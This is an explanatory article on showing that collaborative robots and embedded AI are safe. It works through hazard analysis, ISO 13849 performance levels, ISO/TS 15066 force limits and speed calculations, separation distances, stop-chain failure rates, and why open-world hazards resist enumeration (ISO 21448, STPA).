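# Showing that collaborative robots and embedded AI are safe in an open world

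## What would it take to show that a robot is safe?

A collaborative robot, or "cobot", is built to work in a space that people share with it while it moves. Traditional industrial robots work behind fences. Without a fence, something else has to keep the cobot's arm from injuring the person next to it. Some cobots also contain embedded AI, which is AI software inside a physical machine that affects what the machine does. Anyone who approves such a robot for a factory or a home needs grounds to believe it will not hurt people. Engineers call the work of supplying those grounds assurance, which *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) defines as providing justified confidence that a system has the properties it needs.

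Suppose a robot arm at an assembly bench picks a steel bracket out of a tray, swings round and holds the bracket out to a worker, who bolts it onto a pump. This happens about four hundred times a shift. The plant manager wants an assurance that nothing the arm does could be dangerous.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines the basic terms. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the moving arm, the bracket's sharp edge, or the closing gap between gripper and bench. Risk combines how probable the harm is with how severe it would be. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how often something goes wrong, and whether people can still get out of the way. Engineers can reduce the risk at the bench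 even though the hazards remain as long as the arm moves and the brackets have edges.

### One accident against any number of safe runs

The claim that a robot arm is safe covers every movement it could make in every situation it could meet. A single crushed finger would disprove the claim, but ten thousand bracket handovers without an injury confirm it only for those ten thousand cases. The handovers do show that the arm is good at handing over brackets, but *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI-driven machines, notes that success at a task does not by itself establish safety.

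In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) gave the classic version of this argument for software, that tests can reveal that a program has bugs but never that it has none. Dijkstra's example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. It had 2^54 possible pairs of inputs, and although one multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Exhaustive testing is even less practical for a robot arm. If the range of each of six joints is divided into just 100 positions, the arm has 100^6, or a trillion, postures. Even with the worker standing still, trying each posture once at one per second would take about 32,000 years.

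Dijkstra proposed reasoning from a mechanism's internal structure, as a mathematical proof about a program does, instead of treating it as a black box. A proof can cover all the cases at once, without anyone having to test each one, but it still doesn't establish the manager's sentence. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez et al., 2024), a report on a seminar of safety and machine-learning specialists, observes that such proofs hold relative to a context and typically model only certain core functions. For example, someone might prove that the arm stops whenever its sensor registers a hand. But whether the sensor registers a hand in a grey glove under a flickering lamp depends on the physical world, so the proof has to assume that it does.

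### Why engineers promise less

A robot arm strong enough to lift a steel bracket is strong enough to bruise someone, so using it always carries some risk. An ISO/IEC guide therefore defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. According to the guide, people often misunderstand "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. It also advises against using "safe" or "safety" as an adjective where it adds nothing, and prefers "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

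The wording of safety definitions varies between fields. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 uses "unreasonable" risk, while IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, uses "unacceptable" risk. It also notes that the public tends to think of safety in more absolute terms than engineers do. For automated vehicles, *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) recommends "absence of unreasonable risk" as the top-level claim, with an explicit statement of the remaining risk so that nobody expects zero risk.

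Some researchers think safety requires more than sufficiently low risk. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) describes a proposal by Philip Koopman and William Widen, who work on the safety and law of autonomous vehicles, to define safety as satisfying a set of constraints. Low risk in the usual sense would typically be one constraint, and others would cover legal, ethical and societal matters. For example, a robot that lowered the average risk of injury across a workforce but struck left-handed workers more often than others could still break a constraint on how risk is distributed.

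On either view, finite evidence can now support the claim, at least in principle, because how often harm occurs can be estimated from a representative sample of the cases that will arise. Much of the difficulty with robots in open surroundings starts with getting such a sample.

### The conventional argument

Engineers reduce risk in a fixed order of preference. They first change the design to remove or reduce the hazard, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. ISO/IEC give this order because experience shows that design changes such as a rounded edge last, while guards can fail or be bypassed and users may not follow instructions.

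Some of these measures work only if a control system works correctly, and this part of safety is called functional safety. IEC (2004), an introduction to IEC 61508, gives the example of an electric motor with a heat sensor that cuts the power before the windings overheat. Insulation that withstands the heat is not functional safety, although it protects against the same hazard. Removing a robot's fence makes safety depend much more on sensors and software. The conventional argument that they can provide this safety has four steps.

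Showing that a robot is safe begins with a list of hazards. The designers state the machine's limits: what it is for, where it will stand, how long it will last, and how people might predictably misuse it. They then go through each phase of its life, including cleaning and fault-finding, and write down what could hurt someone. At the bench, the list would include a crushed hand, a blow to the head and a dropped bracket. This process assumes that the list can be finished. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARGOS* that the usual method works through a finite, predefined list of functions, which a robot that takes spoken or written instructions does not have. A missed hazard is hard to correct for later, because the remaining steps are all based on the hazard list.

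Each hazard that the design cannot deal with then gets a safety function, a function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of harm. The IEC gives the example of a machine with a spinning blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. This specifies a trigger, a reaction and a time limit. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a commentary by the German accident insurers on the main standard for machine controls, also lists the operating modes in which the function must be active, the behaviour on loss of power and the conditions for restarting. For the arm, the equivalent might be to stop within a set time whenever a hand enters the gap between gripper and bench. This step assumes that a sensor can detect the trigger and that the machine can reach a safe state,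 a condition in which it does no harm, in time.

Two scales grade how reliable the function must be, the performance level (PL) of ISO 13849 and the safety integrity level (SIL) of IEC 61508. For functions triggered more than once a year, such as the arm's stop, both scales are based on the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The bands below come from IFA (2017), the research institute of the German accident insurers, and from Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026). The last column converts the highest failure rate in each band into running time.

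| Dangerous failures per hour | PL | SIL | At worst, one failure on average in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none | 10,000 hours (about 1 year) |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 | 330,000 hours (38 years) |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 | 1 million hours (114 years) |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 | 10 million hours (1,140 years) |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none | 4 | 100 million hours (11,400 years) |

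These are failure rates of the safety function, not accident rates. A failed stop function injures someone only if a hand enters the gap before anybody notices the fault.

Designers choose the level using a decision tree in ISO 13849, which IFA explain. It asks whether the likely injury is reversible, whether the person enters the danger zone often (more than once every 15 minutes) or stays there long, and whether the person could realistically get out of the way. At the bench, a crushed finger may never heal properly and the worker reaches in every minute or so, so the level is PL d if the worker could dodge the arm and PL e if not. Designers may not count on the control system when they answer the last question, because it might fail, so a slow arm qualifies for PL d only if it physically cannot speed up. The procedure assumes that someone can estimate severity, exposure and human reactions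 for the place where the machine will work, but IFA concede that the likelihood and severity of accidents may not be known.

The designers must then show that the function reaches its required level, so they add up the dangerous failure rates of every part in the chain. Suppose the sensor contributes 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the logic unit 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ and each of six joint drives 1 × 10⁻⁷. The total is 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within the band for PL d but well short of PL e. This total covers only random failures of parts. For design mistakes, especially software errors, the standard prescribes disciplined development and review.

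Verification then checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specified system is fit for its real use. A stop function can pass verification at PL e and still be useless if its sensor is on the wrong side of the bench. According to IFA, the safety-related parts reduce risk only if the safety function was "correctly defined from the outset". The demonstration also assumes that the machine does not change after approval. The roboticist Alan Winfield argued in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017) that a system that learns changes its behaviour and so invalidates its certificate. This objection is weaker if the maker freezes the software before sale, but it applies again with each update. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition of ISO 13849 contains no specific requirements for software that uses AI.

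### Inside the fence and outside it

The four steps work well on the kind of machine they were devised for. IFA applies the whole procedure to a paper-cutting guillotine, which has four operating modes and three significant mechanical hazards: the clamping bar, the falling knife and the knife at rest. A mechanical link hides the resting knife behind the bar, which removes that hazard without electronics. Six safety functions, all at PL e, address the other two. A light curtain protects bystanders who come close by stopping the cut when anyone breaks the beam.

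Closed surroundings are manageable largely because a safety device such as a light curtain does not have to recognise what crosses it. A colleague, a visitor or a dropped broom all trigger it in the same way, and the same reaction is right for all of them. A fence with a switch on its gate similarly reduces many kinds of intrusion into a robot cell to one signal.

In a home or on a street, no gate keeps people away from the robot, and the robot has to work out what it is looking at. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, imagine a robot asked to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The arm can follow a path that touches nothing and still drag the pitcher to the floor. A collision check would pass this movement because the danger comes from how two familiar objects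 are connected. The people near the robot may also include toddlers, who have had no safety training. ISO/IEC note that employers can often control risk through training, procedures and compulsory protective equipment, but that such controls may be missing in homes and public places.

Many workplaces are now less predictable than a machine such as a guillotine but more predictable than a living room. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a production cell in which workers share a cramped space with a robot arm. Collision tops its list of hazards, and the engineers addressed it with speed limits, marked zones and training. They also recorded the hazard that the AI model may cause unexpected actions when its input is unlike its training data, for instance in poor light. To reduce this risk, they added more varied training data and a monitor that flags low-confidence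 predictions before they become robot commands. These measures are sensible, but it is hard to design a safety function for "unexpected actions" because the phrase doesn't specify a trigger. The cell also has a separate emergency-stop circuit that halts all motion regardless of the model's output.

Three properties of these machines make it harder to argue that they are safe. First, they work in open surroundings, where it is hard to list every hazard. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, consider it infeasible to enumerate all the common-sense constraints that a household robot should respect, such as not leaving a blanket on a space heater. Second, they are complex. The IEC acknowledges that nobody can in practice determine every failure mode of a complex electronic system or test all its behaviour. Troubitsyna and colleagues also stress that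 safety belongs to the whole system, so a good score for the camera software does not show that the robot is safe. Third, they have components that are learned from data, which give an engineer no written rules to reason from in the way Dijkstra recommended. A learned component can also cause harm when nothing is broken. A network that overlooks a gloved hand may be running exactly as built, and the failure rates in the table don't include that risk. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) places this kind of risk under a separate road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448.

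## How are collaborative robots made safe today?

In a factory, engineers can often make the conventional safety argument without a fence, because they decide what the robot does, what it holds and who comes near it. The main standard is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the finished installation, and new editions of both came out in 2025. Instead of using a fence, engineers can calculate how hard the arm may touch a person, or how far away the person must be when the arm starts to stop.

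### Why the standard approves applications and not robots

The new Part 2 avoids the term "collaborative robot". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) explains that collaboration relates to the application and not to the robot alone, so engineers can validate only an application as collaborative. Nelson Shea (2025) explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* that an application includes the tool on the end of the arm, the intended use, the program and the workpiece. Roberta Nelson Shea chairs the ISO group responsible for the standard and works for Universal Robots, which makes cobots.

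Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016) reports a talk in which Nelson Shea imagined a "wimpy" arm handling a knife. The arm may be too weak to injure anyone by bumping into them, but the application still needs guarding because a blade can cut with very little force. The same arm may need no fence for light assembly at low speed. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, warn that people who believe cobots are inherently safe may not take adequate precautions.

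Most of the rules for collaborative applications come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 that supplemented the previous edition. It described four ways of working without a fence. In a monitored stop, the arm stands still while a person is in the shared space. In hand guiding, the person steers the arm directly. Speed and separation monitoring slows and stops the arm as a person approaches, while power and force limiting allows contact if it is gentle enough. Only the last two let the arm move on its own near people, so most of the safety argument is about them.

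According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the revision moved the formulas for separation distance into a normative annex, which an installation must follow to conform. The contact limits and the procedure for measuring contact forces are in informative annexes, which only offer guidance. The revision also added cybersecurity requirements. Nelson Shea counts more than 20 required safety functions in Part 1, up from a few in the 2011 edition.

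### Limiting how hard the arm can hit

Power and force limiting is based on what each part of the body can tolerate. ISO distinguishes quasi-static contact, where the robot can clamp a body part against something, from transient contact, where the body part can recoil. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), from the German accident insurers (DGUV), lists limits for both, and ISO/TS 15066 uses the same values. The table shows some of these limits, along with the stiffness of the spring used to represent each body part in tests.

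| Body region | Force when clamped | Force in a free impact | Pressure when clamped | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | 75 N/mm |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 130 N | 110–130 N/cm² | 150 N/mm |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² | 25 N/mm |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 N | 320 N | 180–190 N/cm² | 40 N/mm |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 75 N/mm |

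A contact has to stay within both a force limit and a pressure limit. A padded arm can injure deeper tissue with a high force even when the pressure is low at every point, and a sharp corner can exceed the pressure limit with little force. Below the neck, the force and pressure of a brief impact are allowed to reach twice the limits for clamping if the body part is free to move away. These higher limits don't apply to the head and face.

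The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study of 100 healthy adults. Researchers pressed on 29 points of each person's body and recorded the pressure at which pain began. According to DGUV, each limit is the third quartile of these measurements. About three quarters of the subjects therefore began to feel pain at or below the limit, so contact within the limit can still hurt. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to keep any injury below the lowest grade of a standard injury scale. ISO expected the values to change in later editions, but according to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 revision kept the contact methods unchanged.

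A force limit does not directly specify how fast the arm may move. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that stopping the arm when it detects contact comes too late to reduce the first spike in force by much. The arm therefore has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone to keep that spike within the limit.

Zanella and colleagues derive the permitted speed from a simple model. The arm is a mass m_R that moves at speed v, the body part is a mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them is a spring of stiffness k. After they touch, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force peaks. Since momentum is conserved, the shared speed is

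v* = m_R v / (m_R + m_H)

The kinetic energy was ½ m_R v² before the contact and is ½ (m_R + m_H) v*² at the peak. The difference between them simplifies to ½ μ v², where μ is the "reduced mass" of the pair:

μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

The spring now holds this energy. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k, so the force stays within a limit F as long as ½ μ v² is no more than F²/2k. The highest permitted speed is therefore

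v = F / √(μk)

The model ignores what happens after the peak, so it doesn't matter whether the arm and the hand bounce apart or move on together.

For an arm that could hit a worker's hand in free space, ISO/TS 15066 takes the arm's effective mass to be half its moving mass plus its full load. Zanella and colleagues calculate 5.5 kg for a Franka Emika Panda, a light seven-jointed arm, without a tool or load. The specification gives the hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg, so the reduced mass μ is 0.54 kg. With a stiffness of 75,000 N/m and a force limit of 280 N, the arm may move at 280 / √(0.54 × 75,000), or about 1.4 m/s.

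If the arm instead traps the hand against the bench, the hand can't recoil, so its mass in the model is infinite and μ becomes the full 5.5 kg of the arm. The force limit also falls to 140 N, and the permitted speed drops to 140 / √(5.5 × 75,000), or about 0.22 m/s, less than a sixth of the speed for a free hand. Adding a gripper and steel bracket weighing 2 kg together hardly changes the permitted speed for a free hand, but lowers it to 0.19 m/s for a trapped one.

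Zanella and colleagues criticise how ISO/TS 15066 treats clamped body parts. Its formula lowers the force limit but still uses the mass of a body part that can recoil. For the trapped hand and the bare arm, that gives a speed of about 0.69 m/s, more than three times the speed from the model with a fixed hand. The discrepancy is largest for the neck, the arms and the hands, and workers are especially likely to get their hands trapped.

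Measuring the force should reveal this error. In DGUV's test, engineers fix a device with a spring and a force sensor in place and let the robot run into it. Since the device can't recoil, it behaves like a trapped hand. In the model, a bare arm at 0.69 m/s would hit it with about 450 N. That is too much even under the more lenient reading in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), which allows 280 N during the first half-second of a clamped contact and 140 N after that. Under this reading, the bare arm could hit the device at up to 0.43 m/s, as long as it then quickly reduced the force.

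In practice, the edges of tools and workpieces often determine the permitted force and speed. Suppose the bracket pressed on the back of the trapped hand with an edge 2 mm wide and 20 mm long. The contact area is 0.4 cm² and the lowest pressure limit for the hand is 190 N/cm², so the permitted force is only 76 N and the permitted speed falls from 0.19 to about 0.10 m/s. A knife edge 0.1 mm wide would reduce the force to 3.8 N and the speed to about 5 mm/s. Even then the knife would not be safe, because the limits describe how much pressing a person can tolerate and do not cover cutting.

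Designers also need to know which part of the body the arm might hit. Zanella and colleagues calculate that the Panda could move at about 1.5 m/s on average if it could hit only a chest that was free to recoil. If it might hit a face, the limit is 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if it might also trap the face against something. Few factories have sensors that can reliably tell a chest from a face in time. DGUV therefore asks designers to keep the arm away from people's heads by planning the layout of the workplace and setting monitored limits on where the arm can go. The arm must never touch the eyes or the larynx.

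The effective mass of the arm is also uncertain. It depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow, but the rule that estimates it as half the moving mass gives the same value for every posture and direction. Zanella and colleagues found that the rule generally makes the arm slower than it needs to be, but in some postures it underestimates the mass and so lets the arm move too fast.

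### Stopping before contact

The worker has to touch the bracket during handover, so the contact limits must apply then. But an arm that moved at 0.1 m/s all shift would waste a lot of time when nobody was near. Speed and separation monitoring lets the arm move faster, as long as it can stop before anyone reaches it.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot works at full speed while both are clear. Once a person enters the warning field, the robot's speed falls linearly as they approach, reaching zero at the edge of the protective field. If the protective field ended at 0.6 m and the warning field at 1.6 m, the robot would run at half speed when a person was 1.1 m away.

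The size of the protective field depends on how far the person and the robot can each move before the robot is still. ISO/TS 15066 adds up six terms:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) calculates the sum for a UR5, a small arm from Universal Robots. It assumes that a hand approaches at 0.8 m/s while the robot moves at 0.3 m/s, and that the robot takes 0.08 s to react and another 0.15 s to stop.

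| Term | What it covers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes | 0.184 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.024 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while it brakes | 0.023 m |
| C | How far a hand can intrude before the sensor registers it | 0.080 m |
| Z_d | Error in the measured position of the person | 0.020 m |
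| Z_r | Error in the robot's own position | 0.020 m |
| S_p | Total | about 0.35 m |

The person's movement makes up more than half of the total distance, while the robot's two movements together make up only about an eighth, so the assumed human speed matters most. The paper calls its distance conservative, but the total would be about 0.53 m at 1.6 m/s, the usual assumption for walking speed.

The gap between a person and a robot may shrink considerably while the robot brakes, so comparing the current distance with a fixed threshold is not enough. According to *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the classical rule accounts for this by assuming that the person keeps approaching at a constant speed until the robot has stopped. This assumption is pessimistic when the person is walking past, but the robot doesn't have to predict the person's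 intentions.

For a safeguard with a fixed position, such as a light curtain in front of the bench, ISO 13855 has long used a simpler rule:

S = K × T + C

Here S is the smallest permitted distance between the curtain and the danger zone, K is the person's assumed speed, and T is the time from the trigger until the danger has ended. C is the distance a hand can reach through the curtain before the beams register it. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, give C as 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. A curtain with a d of 30 mm has a C of 128 mm. For a fixed arm that stops in 0.3 s and a walking speed of 1,600 mm/s, the distance is

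S = 1,600 × 0.3 + 128 = 608 mm

The 0.3 s must cover the response times of the curtain and the controller as well as the braking time. Each additional tenth of a second adds 160 mm.

The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 extended this rule. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the new formula as S = K × T + D_DS + Z. D_DS replaces C and also accounts for people reaching over or under the curtain. Z is a margin for factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes. If D_DS is 128 mm and Z is zero, the standard's assumed hand speed of 2,000 mm/s gives 728 mm here. However, designers may use 1,600 mm/s when the result is above 500 mm, which still gives 608 mm.

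The new edition also adds a term for a hazard that keeps moving after the person triggers the safeguard. For a fixed arm, designers can leave this term out by measuring from the furthest point the arm can reach. If they measure from the arm's current position instead, they have to add the distance it travels during the stop. An arm that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and brakes evenly over the next 0.2 s travels 200 mm before it stops, which would raise the required separation to 808 mm.

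These distances are all too short for someone who is running. ISO (2024) covers walking and reaching but not running, jumping or falling. It notes that its approach speed values have worked in practice.

### How reliable is the stop?

A correct distance protects people only if the robot stops. Engineers divide a stop function into detection, evaluation and reaction, and add up the dangerous failure rates of all three. Ding and colleagues, who work for Siemens, cite the company's worked example of an emergency stop. In that example, detection is a button with two monitored channels, evaluation is a fail-safe controller that checks itself for faults, and reaction is a pair of contactors, heavy electrical switches that cut the power to the motors.

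| Subsystem | Dangerous failures per hour | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 12% |
| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 68% |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 20% |
| Total | about 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 100% |

The total corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, or 15,500 years. Ten thousand such chains running continuously would average about two dangerous failures every three years.

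Engineers calculate these rates from data on the components and assumptions about how they fail, rather than by observing a single chain for 15,500 years. For the contactors, they start from how many switching cycles such parts survive and what fraction of failures are dangerous. They then account for the second contactor, which can still cut the power if the first one sticks, and for monitoring that detects at least 99% of dangerous faults. They also have to show that a single cause, such as heat in the cabinet, is unlikely to disable both contactors.

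The exact figure depends on the method. Under IEC 62061, a parallel standard for machine controls, the same contactors have a calculated rate of 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, five times the figure from ISO 13849, and the whole chain has a rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁸. This makes little difference for the approval, because both methods give the chain a top rating for machinery, PL e or SIL 3, and DGUV asks only for PL d for the safety functions of an arm with limited force.

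An emergency stop depends on someone pressing a button, so Ding and colleagues treat it as a supplement to an automatic protective stop. If the bench had an automatic stop, a light curtain or laser scanner would replace the button, and its failure rate would replace the first row of the table. The rest of the calculation would stay the same.

### Why nobody has to trust the motion planner

This calculation doesn't depend on the motion planner, the program that decides where the arm goes. Suppose a serious bug makes the planner send the arm towards the worker as fast as the motors allow, while the worker is still behind the curtain. The designers have allowed for this, because they based the separation distance on the longest stopping time at the highest speed that the arm can reach, or at a lower speed that a separate safety function enforces. When the worker breaks the beam, the curtain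 signals the fail-safe controller, which opens the contactors and cuts power to the motors. The planner has no part in this sequence and can't move a motor without power, so the arm stops before the worker reaches it.

The same reasoning applies to contact. One safety function monitors the arm's speed and stops the arm if it moves faster than permitted, and others monitor force and position. When engineers measure contact, DGUV requires them to disregard any speed or force limit that is not a safety function. If the ordinary program limits the arm to gentle movement, they must switch that limit off for the test or assume the worst case. The result therefore doesn't depend on the program moving the arm gently, and it remains valid if the program is faulty.

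I think this is the conventional argument at its strongest.

With this approach, people have to trust only a few functions, which engineers can specify in a sentence and check thoroughly, instead of all the software that plans and moves the arm. The planner can be large, new or badly written without affecting the claim that the arm stops in time.

The claim covers only harm that a stop or a speed limit prevents. Even with the arm within its speed limit, a planner could open the gripper at the wrong moment and drop the bracket on the worker's foot. Designers have to address that hazard separately, for example with a gripper that stays closed when it loses power.

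### What the method assumes

The calculations need a known task, tool and load. If the gripper and part weighed 3 kg instead of 2 kg, an arm that still moved at 0.19 m/s would press a trapped hand with about 150 N, above the limit of 140 N. DGUV therefore tells users to repeat the contact measurements after changing the program or parts. That is practical for an arm that handles the same bracket for a year, but much less practical for one that picks up unfamiliar objects every hour. ISO (2025) also excludes hazards from handling loads such as molten metal and acids.

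The stopping time must also be known and stay the same. If worn brakes lengthen the stop from 0.3 to 0.4 s, a person who walks through the curtain at 608 mm can reach the danger zone before the arm stops. DGUV lists worn joints and brakes among the reasons a robot's contact forces may change, and recommends yearly inspections.

Another assumption is that stopping a robot does no harm. An arm bolted to a bench usually stays still when its power is cut, but Ding and colleagues point out that a walking humanoid robot would fall over. Even a bolted arm can stop with someone's hand trapped under it, so DGUV requires a way for trapped people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

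Finally, the method depends on assumptions about who is near the robot. DGUV expects operators to be sufficiently qualified and experienced, and other people to be kept out of the shared area unless someone supervises them. The pain study tested healthy adults, and ISO 13855 applies to people aged 14 and over. Part 2 of ISO 10218 has an even narrower scope, covering only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access and that allow only working adults near the robot. It does not apply to consumer products or to service robots that the public can approach. If the plant manager moved the arm from the bench to a shop or a kitchen, Part 2 would no longer cover it, even with the same program and bracket.

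## Why can the hazards of an open world not be listed in advance?

If the plant manager moved the arm from the bench to a kitchen, the engineers would need a new hazard list. They could quickly write down the kinds of harm: the arm could crush, cut, burn or poison someone, or break something. It would be much harder to list the situations in which an ordinary movement leads to one of those harms, because nobody controls these situations in a kitchen as the plant does at the bench.

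### Purpose, context and realization

In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019), Poddey, Brade and colleagues analysed this problem for the engineering company Bosch, mainly with automated cars in mind. They distinguish a machine's purpose, the context in which it works, and its realization, which is the machine as built. They argue that nobody can describe any of the three completely, and that each description depends on the other two.

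The environment in which a machine operates has an unlimited number of features, and new ones appear after the machine goes on sale. Designers have to pick out the features that matter, but these depend on how the machine is built. Metal structures beside a road matter to a car that uses radar, while heat radiation may not matter unless the car has a sensor that heat can disturb.

The purpose is incomplete because people mean more than they state. They can often say what a machine should do in a particular situation, but they can't consider every situation in advance, so they write general instructions. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a robot to "clean the kitchen" and takes for granted that it won't mix bleach with ammonia. As for the realization, a complex machine's behaviour emerges from how its parts interact, so engineers reason about a model of the machine that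 may be wrong.

A factory also has an unlimited number of features, but most do not affect a light curtain. An open context is a problem mainly when the right action depends on details the machine has to recognise.

### How a machine can meet its specification and still do harm

Suppose the engineers at the bench replace the light curtain with a camera and software that recognises hands. They go from a general aim to a test in several steps, and each step adds an assumption.

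| What the engineers write | What they assume |
|---|---|
| The arm must not injure the worker | People agree on what counts as an injury |
| The arm stops when a hand enters the gap | Only hands enter the gap |
| The software detects hands in camera images | The camera has a clear view of the gap |
| The software finds 99.9% of the hands in 10,000 test images | The test images resemble what the camera will see at the bench |

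Suppose a bracket jams and the worker leans in to look at it. The worker's head enters the gap and the arm keeps moving, as specified. Poddey and colleagues call the difference between what people wanted and what such a chain of steps delivers a "deductive gap". Verification can't reveal this difference, because it compares the machine with the specification, which covers only hands.

The arm would fail to respond to a head every time, as would every other arm with the same software, whereas a worn contactor fails at random. Adding a second, identical camera wouldn't help. Better programming at a later stage wouldn't help either, because the programmers work from a requirement about hands, so someone has to go back to the step where heads were left out.

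Tests can compound the mistake of overlooking a hazard. A team that thought only of hands when listing hazards will probably test the robot arm only with hands, and the arm will pass. Poddey and colleagues call this a misleading argument and consider it more harmful than missing evidence because it supports a false belief.

### Why a test sample may not represent the world

The team could instead record many real handovers and use them as a test. The result would apply to future handovers only if the recordings represented them. To check this, the team would compare the recordings with future conditions on every feature that matters, such as lighting and glove colour. However, the team would not check glove colour unless someone suspected that it mattered.

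A large random sample normally solves this problem, because it reflects common features even if nobody has thought of them. But nobody can sample next year's handovers. If the plant changes its glove supplier in the spring, winter recordings can't show how well the software works with the new gloves.

Poddey and colleagues therefore argue that driving a certain number of miles is not enough for an automated car to be approved. They still want road tests, as one source of evidence alongside simulation, analysis of the system and monitoring after release. They acknowledge that there is no unified theory of how to combine such evidence into an approval.

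### Harm without a fault

The car industry has a standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), for harm that occurs even when nothing is broken. It covers "safety of the intended functionality", which means the absence of unreasonable risk from shortcomings in a vehicle's specification or performance. The older standard for faults in vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, instead assumes that the specified function is safe.

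In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on a highway. The shortcoming is the system's limited ability to tell signs from cars. The circumstances that lead to the mistake are the "triggering condition". A shortcoming can stay harmless for years until a triggering condition occurs.

The standard divides situations, which it calls scenarios, into four areas. The examples below apply this division to the camera at the bench.

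| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A bare hand in good light, which the software detects | A grey glove under a flickering lamp, which the software often misses |
| **Unknown** | A situation that nobody considered and that turns out to be harmless | A situation that nobody considered and that leads to an injury |

Engineers can deal with known hazardous situations by improving the system, restricting what it does or handing control to a person. They can't do this for situations they haven't thought of, so they search for such situations and estimate the remaining risk. They might aim for a long test run without hazardous behaviour, in conditions that represent real use. Even then, the run would have to be extremely long to rule out rare dangers.

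Poddey and colleagues criticised an early version of the standard for covering only driver assistance and giving too little support for checking safety after release. The 2022 edition covers all levels of driving automation and adds a chapter on what to monitor once the system is in use. This addresses part of the criticism, but engineers still can't know how many unknown hazardous situations remain.

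### Looking for hazards in the control structure

Engineers can search for hazards more systematically than by brainstorming. Traditionally, they consider how each component might fail and what would follow. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, argue that this approach misses accidents in which every component meets its requirements. One of their examples is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs registered the ground. Engineers expected the sensors to give false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software requirements. The false signals triggered the software to shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

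Their alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. Analysts name the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They draw a control structure, a diagram showing which people and devices control what, and the commands and feedback between them. They then ask when each command would be unsafe, and finally work out what could cause that. According to *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a command can be hazardous if it is missing, wrong for the situation, too early, too late, too long or too short.

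The command that opens the gripper at the bench is hazardous if it comes before the worker has hold of the bracket, because the bracket would then fall on someone's foot. Suppose the controller sends this command when a sensor registers a tug. If the bracket catches on the pump, the sensor registers the same tug, and the gripper opens although nobody is holding the bracket. An analysis of component failures could easily miss this hazard, because the sensor, controller and gripper have all worked correctly.

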